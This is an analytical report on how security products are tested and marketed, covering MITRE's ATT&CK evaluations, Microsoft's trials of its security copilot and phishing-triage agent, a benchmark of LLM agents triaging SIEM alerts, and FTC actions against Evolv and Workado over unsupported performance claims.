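*StealthCup* (2025) describes a hacking contest in which teams tried to break into a network without setting off its detectors and could adapt as they went. Their detection scores fell steeply, which suggests that they quickly learned which methods to avoid. The commercial products raised fewer alerts than the open-source ones but also caught fewer attacks. The contest doesn't contradict MITRE's results, because it focused on attacks on user accounts and industrial systems, which MITRE's tests mostly don't cover. But it suggests that a product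 that does well against a fixed script may do worse against people trying to evade it.

Shen and colleagues also object that percentages treat every step as equally important. A product with 95% visibility into the 2022 attack could have missed the five steps that mattered most. One step loaded a malicious file that carried out the steps after it. An analyst who missed it would have struggled to connect the later activity to the original break-in, while missing the loading of a different file would have made little difference.

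By 2025 the average detection score was almost 100%, according to Techzine. Either the remaining products were all excellent at this test or it had become too easy for them. In both cases, ranking products by MITRE's scores had become as hard as ranking them by the antivirus laboratories' scores.

### Why vendors left

Part of the reason for the high average was that fewer vendors took part:

| Round | Participants |
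|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 |
| 2019 | 21 |
| 2020 | 29 |
| 2022 | 30 |
| 2023 | 29 |
| 2024 | 19 |
| 2025 | 11 |

The first four figures are from Shen and colleagues and the rest are from Techzine, though *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) gives the 2023 figure as 30. Eleven of the 19 vendors in the 2024 round did not return in 2025. Three others joined, including CrowdStrike, which had not taken part in 2024.

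Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks all announced before the 2025 results that they were withdrawing, and gave similar reasons. Microsoft said it wanted to focus on its Secure Future Initiative and new products. SentinelOne (2025) said it wanted to prioritize "customer-focused initiatives" and its product plans. Palo Alto Networks said it wanted to speed up work on its platform. It added that it still believed in independent tests, and cited good results from SE Labs and AV-Comparatives.

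Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, accepted that taking part required a lot of staff time. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), he also admitted that MITRE may have made the test too hard that year, and that it had let a forum for planning the tests with vendors lapse. Vishal Santharam, a product manager at the software company ManageEngine, pointed to the counting of alerts and the new cloud attacks. Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike, which still took part that year, called the evaluations "vendor theater", in which companies spent heavily on publicity and did little for security.

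The official reason is probably part of the explanation, but the test had required staff in earlier years too, and Microsoft was still using its results in advertising in December 2024. The three vendors may also have feared a bad score. That fits Palo Alto Networks less well than the vendors that had done badly, since the company says its product got 100% in both previous rounds. But a vendor that has already advertised 100% twice gains little from a third perfect score and could be embarrassed by a 93%. None of the three has said that such a fear influenced its decision. Trifiletti, writing for MITRE, attributes changes in participation to "the natural tempo of the program", which is a weak explanation for losing almost two-thirds of the participants in three years.

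### What a voluntary test can do

MITRE got 30 competing companies to let it publish what their products had missed. Buyers of SIEM and behaviour analytics never had anything comparable. The published grades also let others check the companies' marketing. Shen and colleagues could contradict CrowdStrike's claim of 100% because MITRE had released the data for all 174 steps. When MITRE began measuring false alarms, it exposed a weakness that six years of detection grades had not revealed.

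It is harder to say whether the test achieved its main aim of improving products. Vendors have said they learned from it, but MITRE imitates different attackers each year, and Clancy warns against treating the results as a measure of progress over time. A product that scores 75% one year and 90% the next may have improved or faced an easier attack.

MITRE's decision not to rank products probably made vendors more willing to take part. NSS Labs had graded products publicly and ended up in court with CrowdStrike, while MITRE worked with vendors and left readers to judge the results. The drawback was that vendors wrote the verdicts themselves. Without naming a winner, MITRE could still have published a standard summary for each product, giving the share of steps that raised an alert on the first run, the false positive rate and the number of alerts. Vendors could still have chosen a flattering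 number, but buyers would have had an official one to compare it with.

The deeper weakness is that MITRE tests only vendors that volunteer. Adding harmless background activity, alert counts and cloud attacks made the test more useful to buyers but also gave vendors more reason to stay away. Antivirus laboratories can test some products without the vendor's consent, as MRG Effitas does. Under MITRE's rules, a vendor that expects a poor result can decline to take part and give another reason, such as that its engineers are busy. Large customers could change this by refusing to buy products without a recent result, but the withdrawals of 2025 suggest that the vendors that withdrew did not expect them to.

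MITRE has tried to win vendors back. It promised to revive the forum and, in February 2026, set up an advisory council for ATT&CK. In May, the Canadian security company Field Effect (2026) announced that it would take part in the 2026 evaluations. By early December, neither a list of participants nor any results for the 2026 enterprise round appeared to be public.

Without waiting for them, VectorCertain tested its own product with methods "aligned" with MITRE's 2025 round and issued a press release reporting 100% protection and a 0% false positive rate. The company said plainly that these were internal results, not MITRE's. The false positive rate was based on 13 harmless actions, too few to rule out a true rate of 20%.

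Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have joined PIVOT, a rival test that SE Labs unveiled in September 2026. SE Labs' testers also imitate known attackers, but the company says that vendors get no notice of when attacks will come and may not use artificial settings. Analysts at Gartner and Forrester can examine the evidence before publication. These rules address some of the main complaints about MITRE's test, but PIVOT also relies on vendors choosing to take part. SE Labs ran the pilot in private and expects to publish the first full results in January 2027, so no vendor has yet had to decide whether to take part again after a poor published result.

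## Security copilots and AI SOC agents: what the vendors' trials measured

Products that detect attacks still leave people to investigate the alerts. Vendors sell security copilots and AI SOC agents to speed up that work, so a test of them has to measure analysts as well as software. Microsoft has run randomised trials, which are a much better method than the customer testimonials SIEM vendors relied on. The trials assign the tool to analysts at random, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to come from better analysts choosing to use it. Microsoft's researchers published weak results alongside good ones. But the trials were not independent, because Microsoft built the products, chose the tasks and published the results.

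### Four tasks with a copilot

*Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) tested 147 security professionals. They logged in to Defender XDR, Microsoft's console for investigating attacks, which held records of a ransomware attack and a fraud committed through a hijacked mailbox. Half had Microsoft's copilot built into the console.

| Task | Accuracy with the copilot | Time with the copilot |
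|---|---|---|
| Explaining a malicious script | 12% higher | 10% less (could be chance) |
| Answering questions about the incident | 1% lower (could be chance) | 21% less |
| Choosing a response | 1% higher (could be chance) | 26% more |
| Writing a summary | 49% more key facts | 46% less |
| Overall | 7% higher (first three tasks) | 23% less |

Edelman and colleagues calculated the time savings by estimating how long people without the copilot would have needed to match the accuracy of those with it. Suppose that people without it score 9 points in 40 minutes on average, and that those among them who score 10 take 45 minutes. If copilot users average 10 points in 36 minutes, the method compares 36 with 45 and reports a saving of 20%, although the two groups' average times differed by only 10%. This is a reasonable way to avoid rewarding people who rush, but it assumes that people without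 the copilot would have reached the higher score by working longer.

Edelman and colleagues say the response task was slow because the copilot often took more than 20 seconds to load. That is plausible, because this task was by far the shortest of the four.

The summary result is the most impressive in the table and the hardest to interpret. Microsoft's experts listed 15 key facts about the incident, and a language model counted how many appeared in each summary. Professionals with the copilot included 6.95 on average, while those without it included 4.67. The copilot group could paste in the tool's own summary unchanged, so the trial partly compared the copilot's writing with that of professionals. Nobody asked the grading model to look for unsupported statements, so a summary with seven correct facts and three invented ones would beat one with five correct facts and no inventions. This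 is like scoring a detector on recall and ignoring its false alarms. An invented detail could lead a response team to disconnect the wrong server.

The white paper also acknowledges that the tasks closely matched the copilot's features. Subjects had to work out what a particular script did, but an analyst at work must first notice that the script matters. The professionals also had none of their usual tools, which probably slowed the group without the copilot more than the group with it.

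### Thirty-eight minutes or five

Microsoft ran the same trial on 149 novices with basic IT skills. Those with the copilot got 35% more of the multiple-choice questions right. They estimated that it had saved them 38 minutes on average, but they finished only about 5 minutes sooner than the novices without it.

Edelman and colleagues point out that many people in the second group gave up and guessed, which shortened their times. The copilot users may also have been imagining how long it would take to do the work equally well without help. The researchers still call the users' answer a sharp overestimate, by a factor of about seven. They conclude that their subjects "can feel how much more productive they are", but the novices could feel only that the tool helped and were badly wrong about how much.

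Much of the other evidence for these products is people's impressions of time saved. Microsoft (2026) advertises that its phishing agent saves analysts at St. Luke's University Health Network more than 200 hours a month, but does not explain how the savings were measured.

### Eighty-nine customers

A laboratory trial can't show what happens in a working SOC. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organisations that had started using Microsoft's copilot with 88 similar ones that had not. The data covered 95,522 incidents over 180 days. The study compared the change in time to close an incident after each organisation adopted the copilot with the change at its counterpart over the same period.

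In the first month, adopters were 3% slower than the comparison group. They were 13% faster in the second month and 30% faster from the third month on. Only the last difference was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.0487 against the usual threshold of 0.05. If the copilot made no difference and the three periods were independent, at least one of them would still show a significant difference about one time in seven. The 30% estimate stayed between 23% and 33% when Bono and colleagues varied their method, though most of the p-values rose slightly above 0.05.

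The paper acknowledges that something other than the copilot may explain the improvement. For example, a SOC whose budget has just grown might buy the copilot and hire more analysts in the same month. The organisations that bought it probably also had the most to gain, in which case the result would overstate the benefit to others.

The study also did not measure whether analysts closed incidents correctly. This is the larger gap for a buyer, because a SOC could have scored extremely well by dismissing every incident as a false alarm after one minute.

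### How the phishing agent reached 6.5

Many companies ask staff to report suspicious emails, and most of the reported emails turn out to be harmless. Microsoft's phishing agent judges each one and gives a reason. It closes the reports it considers harmless, so that analysts never see them. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested it as follows:

1. Microsoft drew 93 emails at random from those its employees had reported. Experts judged 11 to be malicious and 82 harmless. The agent got all 93 right.
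2. An agent without errors can't show how analysts handle its mistakes, so the researchers faked some. They gave some malicious emails a false "harmless" verdict with a believable reason, and some harmless emails a false "malicious" one.
3. Each of 167 outside security analysts received 25 emails. The agent's verdict was right on four malicious and 19 harmless ones, and wrong on one of each. Its precision and recall in the trial were therefore both 80%.
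4. One group saw the emails in random order with no mention of AI. Another saw the ones the agent had flagged first, but did not know why they came first. A third also saw the agent's verdicts and reasons.
5. Everybody judged all 25 emails. Bono then calculated what would have happened if the agent had hidden the ones it cleared, as the real product does.

The headline figures come from the calculation in step 5. Analysts who saw the verdicts worked through the whole queue in 11% less time than those without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

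An invented example shows how hiding emails produces a much larger number. Suppose that staff report 1,000 emails, of which 100 are malicious. An analyst takes two minutes over each and recognises 80% of the malicious ones:

| | No agent | Agent with no errors | Agent with 80% precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails the analyst reads | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Minutes spent | 2,000 | 200 | 200 |
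| Malicious emails found | 80 | 80 | 64 |
| Malicious emails found per minute | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

An analyst can find more malicious emails per minute even as more attacks get through. With the faultless agent, the analyst finds ten times as many per minute but the same number in total. With the other agent, the analyst finds eight times as many per minute but a fifth fewer in total. The time saved is still valuable, because the analyst can spend the other 30 hours on something else.

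Bono's results follow this pattern:

| | No agent | Agent with no errors | Agent with 80% precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails found per minute, compared with no agent | 1 | 6.5 times | 5.0 times |
| The same, if 20% of emails are malicious | 1 | 4.0 times | 3.1 times |
| Precision | 42% | 100% | 88% |
| Recall | 79% | 88% | 70% |
| F1 (precision and recall combined) | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

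The 6.5-fold gain and the "77%" improvement in accuracy both come from the middle column. The "77%" is the rise in F1 from 0.53 to 0.93, much of which was automatic because an analyst who sees only malicious emails can't raise a false alarm. With the less accurate agent, F1 rose by 48%.

Bono writes that 80% precision and recall are close to what Microsoft has measured internally on large samples. The headline figures are therefore for a better agent than Microsoft believes it has. The perfect record on 11 malicious emails is weak evidence to the contrary, since an agent with 80% recall would catch all 11 about one time in twelve. Bono also reports a fivefold gain, which would still be very good.

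The fall in recall deserves more attention than Bono gives it. The agent flagged 80% of malicious emails and analysts confirmed 88% of those, so together they caught 70%. Analysts without the agent caught 79%. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates a loss of 4 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. The trial was too small to support Bono's conclusion that the agent raised productivity without reducing protection. By a rough calculation from the published p-value, the true effect could be anywhere from 15 points worse to 8 points better, while Bono's own example of an acceptable change was 3 points either way.

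The paper also doesn't compare the agent's performance with and without analysts. An agent with 80% precision and recall has an F1 of 0.80 on its own, slightly better than the 0.77 it achieved with analysts checking its work. The analysts dismissed some of its false alarms, but also 12% of the real attacks it had caught.

### When the agent wrongly clears an attack

Analysts who saw a false "harmless" verdict on a malicious email missed the attack 46% of the time, while analysts without AI missed 17% of the same emails. Those who saw the agent's verdicts were about as likely as the others to accept a harmless email as malicious, so they were misled by the false reassurance rather than by a habit of agreeing with every verdict.

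Out of 100 attacks that the agent wrongly clears, analysts without AI would catch 83, and analysts who see its verdict would catch 54. Bono argues for hiding the cleared emails because analysts who read them will mostly agree with the agent anyway. But analysts would then catch none of the 100, so the same results could also be a reason to keep showing them the emails.

Hiding the cleared emails from analysts may still be sensible. In the trial, an analyst who read 20 of them caught an average of about 0.5 attacks. Whether that is worth most of an hour depends on how much a missed phishing email costs the company. As a compromise, giving analysts a random sample of the cleared emails without the verdicts would take less time.

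The miss rates are uncertain because the researchers made the false clearances from emails that the agent had actually judged correctly. The agent's genuine mistakes may involve more deceptive emails, which analysts would also find harder to judge. The trial also didn't include attackers who write emails specifically to fool the agent.

### From the paper to the advertisement

A March 2026 Microsoft post promoting its security agents cites "independent randomized controlled studies" in which analysts using the phishing agent worked up to 78% faster, gave 77% more accurate verdicts and "identified 6.5 times more malicious emails".

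The post doesn't name the studies, but the last two figures match Bono's. Bono works for Microsoft, and the trial tested Microsoft's product on emails reported by Microsoft's staff. The analysts came from outside the company, which may be why the post calls the research independent, but a buyer would not understand "independent" that way.

The claim that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails can't be true. Analysts without it found 79% of the malicious emails, so 6.5 times as many would be more than five times the number that existed. With a faultless agent, analysts found about 1.1 times as many as those without one. With an agent as accurate as Microsoft's internal measurements suggest, they found about a tenth fewer. The 6.5-fold increase was in malicious emails found per analyst minute, and omitting "per analyst minute" made a time saving look like better detection.

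Bono's paper does not report the 78% increase in speed. Microsoft may have worked it out from data it has not published.

In another example from the post, a telecommunications company used an agent to sort more than 40,000 alerts about possible data leaks in 90 days, "surfacing the 10% most critical". A SIEM vendor could have advertised a similar result twenty years ago. Microsoft does not report how many real leaks were in the other 90% of alerts.

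Microsoft now includes the copilot in two of its main business licences at no extra cost, so having the product no longer shows that a customer values it. The same happened with behaviour analytics.

### One model, two very different miss rates

Researchers outside Microsoft have counted the attacks that AI agents dismiss. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called ALERT-BENCH, in which the researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity, including an attack, through a working SIEM. An agent received one alert at a time, searched the logs and decided whether to close the alert or pass it to an analyst. The researchers knew which of the 1,247 alerts came from the attack.

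They tried five common ways of organising an agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst 70.2%. The transcripts show some of the reasons:

- Agents often treated an empty search as proof of innocence. One design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, and 30.3% when they found something. An empty result may mean only that the agent searched for the wrong thing.
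- Asking an agent to review its own work made it worse. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions this way and spoiled 79 right ones.
- Agents looked no harder before closing an alert than before passing it on, although nobody may ever look at a closed alert again.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed an agent to avoid these faults. One copy of the model gathers evidence and commits to a conclusion. Another argues against the conclusion without seeing the reasoning. A third decides what to do with the alert, and needs stronger evidence to close it than to pass it on. On the same alerts and with the same model, this agent missed 3.1% and cost about 11 cents an alert.

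| | Attack alerts missed | Alerts sent to analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Three investigations and a majority vote | 54.2% | 8.5% |
| The researchers' own design | 3.1% | 18.4% |
| A perfect agent | 0% | 18.0% |
| A program that closes every alert | 100% | 0% |

A vendor selling the majority-vote agent could truthfully advertise that it removes more than 91% of analysts' alerts, but the much better agent removes fewer because it sends the attacks to a person.

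The researchers did not test commercial products, so these miss rates are not estimates for them. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is far behind the best models of late 2026. The attack was also unusual, because 220 of its 225 alerts came from scanning websites for hidden pages and weaknesses. The new agent missed one of the two alerts for a far more serious step, the attacker gaining administrator rights, but two alerts are too few to support any conclusion.

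The comparison makes the new design look somewhat better than it is, because its inventors adjusted its instructions using other alerts from the same attack. The design did almost as well on a different attack, missing one of 20 alerts. Most of the improvement probably came from how one copy of the model collected and recorded evidence, rather than from the debate between copies. In a smaller test, that copy missed only 7.4% of alerts when it worked alone.

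The result illustrates why elicitation matters when judging capability claims. GPT-4.1 triaged alerts well on this test once the work was organised differently, but a sceptic who had tried only the five common designs might have concluded that it could not do so reliably. A buyer therefore cannot predict how many attacks a product will miss just from knowing which model it uses.

### What SOCs report

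In the 2026 SANS survey, 79% of respondents used AI or machine learning, but only 36% had made it part of a defined workflow. Crowley warns that analysts may accept confident, well-written answers they cannot check. The 46% miss rate in Bono's trial suggests this danger is real, even for professionals.

The 79% figure is a weak measure of copilot use in SOCs, because "machine learning" also covers behaviour analytics and the classifiers in antivirus software. Survey estimates of adoption vary widely. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey for the vendor Prophet Security, reports that 40% of 250 respondents run AI in their SOC.

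Surveys disagree even more about whether AI helps. SOC-CMM, a scheme for assessing how well-developed a SOC is, surveyed about 200 SOCs early in 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), about 10% said AI had delivered excellent value and 19% good value, while the remaining 71% reported some value or none. But in *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), by Darktrace, which sells defensive AI, 96% of respondents said that defensive AI significantly improved their capabilities.

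Different questions may explain part of the gap, since a tool can improve a SOC's capabilities and still be poor value. Some respondents may also have confused different types of AI, as Darktrace concedes in *Chapter 3* (2026) of its report. The 71% includes both people who found AI fairly useful and people who found it useless, so it doesn't mean that AI has failed in seven SOCs out of ten.

The SOC-CMM figures also reached many readers through an article contributed by a vendor, Conifers. Conifers uses them to argue that the "first wave" of AI tools disappointed because each tool worked in isolation, and that SOCs need a "second wave" of connected agents. It launched such a product in May 2026, the month the SOC-CMM report came out. In the article, Conifers asserts that the satisfied 10% have connected systems, but gives no figures comparing their systems with everyone else's.

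Among the teams in Prophet Security's survey that already use AI, 72% said it had cut investigation time by at least a quarter. They may be right, and Microsoft's first trial found a reduction close to a quarter. But the novices in that trial were also sure of their figure of 38 minutes. None of these survey figures measures how many attacks the tools missed.

### Agents, copilots and older automation

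"AI SOC agent" is now a product category. SC Media's *Guide helps organizations evaluate AI in security operations centers* (2026) reports that Gartner has placed it at the Peak of Inflated Expectations, and that many vendors give oversimplified demonstrations. Gartner also expects 70% of SOCs to try AI agents and 15% to see results, according to Barros's *Gartner: 70% of SOCs will pilot AI agents* (2026), an article sponsored by Prophet Security. Prophet Security, which sells these agents, also helped write the buyers' guide that SC Media describes.

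Critics accuse some vendors of "agent washing", or selling older automation as agents. SOCs have long used SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software, which carries out fixed sequences of steps. For example, it might look up the sender of a suspicious email, check the link against a list and delete the message. A vendor can add a language model that writes a paragraph at the end of the sequence and call the result an agent.

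The agents in ALERT-BENCH decided what to search for next based on what they had found, which a fixed sequence of searches can't do. A buyer can test for this by giving the product two alerts that look the same at first but have different evidence behind them. If it runs identical searches on both, it is probably following a script.

Microsoft's phishing agent is harder to classify. Unlike older filters, it reads an email and explains its verdict in plain language. But 83% of the 6.5-fold gain came from hiding the emails it cleared, and any classifier with the same error rates would have produced that part. The other 17% came from the verdicts and explanations.

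The agent's record may also get more credit than the evidence supports. Category relabelling usually helps a vendor leave a poor record behind, but a vendor can also apply a good record to a new product. In the March 2026 post, Microsoft announced a Security Alert Triage Agent that extends the phishing agent's work to alerts about user accounts and cloud services. Bono's trial didn't test either type of alert, and the post cites no trial that did.

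Vendors have a strong commercial reason to let agents close alerts without human review. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) simulated the costs and savings of using language models in a SOC and found most arrangements unprofitable. With the most accurate models and little uncertainty about their performance, full autonomy raised the initial investment a SOC could recover from about 10% to between 80% and 90% of its annual-style running costs. The simulations assume that the finished work is as good as a human's, so they count the time spent redoing mistakes but not the damage from missed attacks.

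In *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026) argues that agents should pass practical tests before they close alerts. One test any SOC can run is to recheck a random sample of closed alerts. Suppose an agent closes 2,000 alerts a week, and analysts recheck 100 of them without seeing its verdicts and find no attacks. The SOC can then be fairly confident that attacks make up less than 3% of the closed alerts, but that could still be almost 60 a week. Lowering that limit to 6 a week would take about 1,000 rechecks with no attacks found. It is quicker to stage 100 attacks that set off alerts and count how many of those alerts the agent closes.

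## When a regulator asks for the evidence: Evolv and other US cases

A regulator can make a vendor produce evidence for its claims. Others who doubted a security vendor's claim usually had to find evidence against it themselves, and NSS Labs ended up in court after trying. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has demanded evidence from several sellers of AI products, including Evolv, which makes weapons scanners, and Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text.

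### The substantiation rule

Under the FTC's substantiation rule, a company must have adequate evidence for an objective claim before making it. The FTC announced the principle in 1972, in a case about Pfizer's advertisements for a sunburn treatment. If a company advertises that tests prove a claim, it must have those tests. Otherwise, how much evidence is adequate depends on the claim, the harm it would do if false, the cost of testing it and what experts in the field would expect.

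Suppose a vendor advertises that its product blocks 95% of new ransomware, a figure it made up. A laboratory later tests the product and measures 96%. The claim was true, but the vendor still broke the rule because it had no evidence when it published the advertisement.

The rule shifts most of the work of testing a claim from the buyer to the seller. Few customers could test the 95% figure themselves, but the vendor has the product and the engineers, and should have run the test already. In court the FTC must still prove that the vendor's evidence was inadequate, but it doesn't have to measure the product's true detection rate. Only the FTC can enforce the law behind the rule, so a customer who sues over an advertisement usually has to show that it was false.

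### What Evolv promised

Evolv's scanner, Express, uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to judge the size, shape and composition of the objects people carry through it. More than 800 schools in 40 states had it by November 2024, when the FTC accused Evolv of making false or unsupported claims that Express would:

- detect all weapons
- ignore harmless belongings, without anyone having to empty pockets or bags
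- work faster and more accurately than metal detectors, with fewer false alarms
- cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

A single missed weapon refutes the claim that the scanners detect all weapons. In October 2022 a scanner missed a seven-inch knife, which somebody then used to stab a student. After the school raised the scanner's sensitivity, the false alarm rate doubled to 50%, according to Gizmodo's account of the FTC's court filing. Other scanners missed an off-duty police officer's weapon and raised alarms over laptops, binders and water bottles.

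Like a malware classifier, Express flags more harmless items when set to catch more dangerous ones. Evolv might have found one setting that supported its claim about weapons and another that supported its claim about harmless belongings, but a school has to use a single setting. If the 50% means that Express flags half of all students without weapons, a school of 1,000 would search about 500 of them every morning. At 30 seconds each, those searches would take more than four hours of staff time, using up much of the promised saving.

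In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive scanner setting to detect more knives. It warned customers that the scanner would still miss some knives and raise more false alarms, and that they might need more staff. The FTC said in its press release that the setting was meant to reduce false alarms, which can't be right, because Evolv expected more of them.

A trial in the New York subway produced unusually complete figures. EFF, a digital rights group, reports 2,749 scans, 118 false positives, 12 knives and no guns. Assuming the scanners found all 12 knives, about 9% of alarms were true, and the false positive rate was about 4%. That false positive rate is far below the 50% at the school, but subway passengers carry different things and the settings may have differed. Nobody reported how many weapons the scanners missed. A low count of weapons is weak evidence that a scanner is useless, because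 some people may leave a knife at home when they know they could be scanned.

The FTC also objected to Evolv's insistence that Express was a "weapons detection" system and not a metal detector. Yaron Dori, a lawyer, quotes the FTC's reply that this was "solely a marketing distinction", because Express detects only metal, and metallic objects that aren't weapons can set it off. The label was valuable to Evolv, since by EFF's account Express cost five times as much as a traditional metal detector.

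### The "fully independent" test

Evolv had also advertised a test of Express by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as the work of a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the FTC's allegations that Evolv helped to design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. If these allegations are true, the test was not independent.

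Evolv had also claimed a British endorsement. Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims* reports that the BBC had found Evolv's statements about UK government testing were untrue.

Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, describes a less favorable test report, in which Evolv Express detected certain pistols only 92% of the time. The report recommended telling potential customers plainly what the tests had found. A school that knew the detection rate could have planned for missed pistols, perhaps by searching some bags at random.

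### What the settlement required

Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court decided whether they were true. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) sets out the terms, and a judge approved it on 5 December 2024. Evolv may make claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs, test results or its use of AI only if they are not misleading and it already has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. This evidence must be tests or other research done objectively by qualified people, using methods their profession accepts as accurate.

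Evolv can still advertise a detection rate if it has measured one properly, although EFF described the restriction as a ban on all such claims and asked what Evolv had left to sell.

Evolv also had to let some schools cancel their contracts within 60 days of receiving a notice. The offer covered schools that had signed between April 2022 and June 2023, but not those that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or bought extra ones more than 45 days after they started using Express. Schools that had run pilots were presumably excluded because they had a chance to check the claims. But a pilot reveals false alarms, and it reveals missed weapons only if the school plants some as a test, so it was a poor substitute for the evidence Evolv was supposed to have.

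Evolv paid no fine and no refunds. In 2021 the Supreme Court had ruled that the part of the law the FTC used against Evolv allows only injunctions, which are orders to do or stop doing something. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) supports the case but argues that even letting schools cancel their contracts went too far, because releasing them from future payments amounted to a refund. Ferguson replied that this only stopped Evolv from enforcing contracts it had won by deception, but conceded that it was on "the very edge" of the FTC's authority.

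Evolv said afterwards that the FTC had questioned its past marketing and "did not challenge the core efficacy" of its products, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*. The order does concern marketing, but the FTC had alleged that Express failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings, and reliable detection seems to be the core efficacy of a weapons scanner.

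### Workado and the 98.3%

Workado advertised that its AI Content Detector could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether a person or an AI had written a text. It said the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays, and could recognise the output of ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, however, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and published it free online. They had trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

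The students who developed the model got the 98.3% by testing it on academic text. They had also published much worse results for other text, where its best accuracy was 74.5% and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Those results were evidence against Workado's claim, and Workado had not run its own test on the marketing copy its customers submitted.

The FTC then confused two of these numbers. In its April 2025 press release, the FTC gave the accuracy on general text as 53%, and an official called the product "no better than a coin toss". The complaint shows that 53.2% is the recall. Suppose the students tested 1,000 non-academic texts, half of them by AI, and that both figures come from that test:

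| | Written by AI | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as AI | 266 | 21 |
| Not flagged | 234 | 479 |

Accuracy is 745 out of 1,000, or 74.5%. A coin toss would flag about as many of the AI texts, roughly 250, but it would also flag about 250 of the human texts, while the detector flagged 21. On these assumptions, the detector was much better than a coin toss, but its accuracy was far below 98.3%. It was least useful to the marketers Workado was courting, who wanted to know whether their AI-written copy would pass as human, because it would have cleared nearly half of such copy whether or not it read as machine-written.

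The FTC's *Decision and Order* against Workado was issued in August 2025 and runs for 20 years. Each time Workado repeats a claim about detection, it must have adequate and timely evidence, so it can't rely forever on a test of an old version. The company must keep records of where its test data came from, how it kept training data out of the test, and why the data suit the product's expected use. It must also keep any evidence that contradicts its claims. Each violation can cost Workado up to $53,088.

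Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require third-party testing. The FTC declined, saying the duty to hold evidence was enough. Buyers may not see that evidence. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a duty to post a statement of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order contains no such duty, although one of its clauses still refers to it by name.

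### Whether the orders still stand

Both orders appear to be in force in late 2026. The FTC's case page for Evolv listed no change to the order in September 2026, though the page gives little history. The Workado page listed none in January.

In July 2025 the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and drop any that unduly burdened AI innovation. According to Inside Privacy, the first order the FTC dropped, in December 2025, was against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that customers could have used to produce fake reviews. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC decided that offering a tool that somebody might misuse was not illegal. It added that it would keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do.

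In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over allegations that they falsely claimed to offer an AI marketing service called "Active Listening". Ferguson, who had supported the Evolv complaint in full, was chairman when the FTC issued the Workado order and withdrew the Rytr one.

### What sellers can still say

The rule applies to objective claims but not to vague praise. Workado also called its detector "one of the most trusted in the industry". The FTC quoted that line in its complaint but based its charge on the accuracy figure. A company worried about the rule can avoid the need for a test by replacing "98% accurate" with "industry-leading".

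Forecasts also mostly escape regulators' demands for evidence, because nobody can prove today that next year's model will do the work of a whole SOC. The FTC can act if a forecast implies present evidence that the company lacks, as when a seller promises customers a particular income, but an honest opinion about the future is not deceptive just because it turns out wrong.

Claims that nobody can test are harder for a regulator to challenge. In principle, the rule should be tougher on them than a buyer can be, because a seller can't have evidence for a claim that no evidence could bear on. But a seller challenged over "without this you are exposed" can reply that it meant only that an attack was possible, which takes almost no evidence to support. The regulator would then have to show that customers took the claim to mean something stronger.

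Even for measurable claims, it is unclear how much testing is enough. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, says that standards of evidence for AI performance are still developing. Enforcement is also slow. Workado began advertising its detector's accuracy by November 2022 and stopped in June 2024, more than a year before the final order.

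### Legal duties on AI developers' own statements

The FTC's rule applies to large AI developers as it does to Workado. Two other kinds of law also cover what developers say:

| | Who can sue | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| FTC substantiation rule | The FTC | The company lacked adequate evidence for an objective claim |
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | A statement about catastrophic risk was materially false or misleading |
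| Securities law | Regulators and investors | A statement that matters to investors was false or misleading, and often that the company knew or was reckless |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models or about how they manage those risks. A catastrophe means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not misstate whether they follow their own published safety framework. These large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

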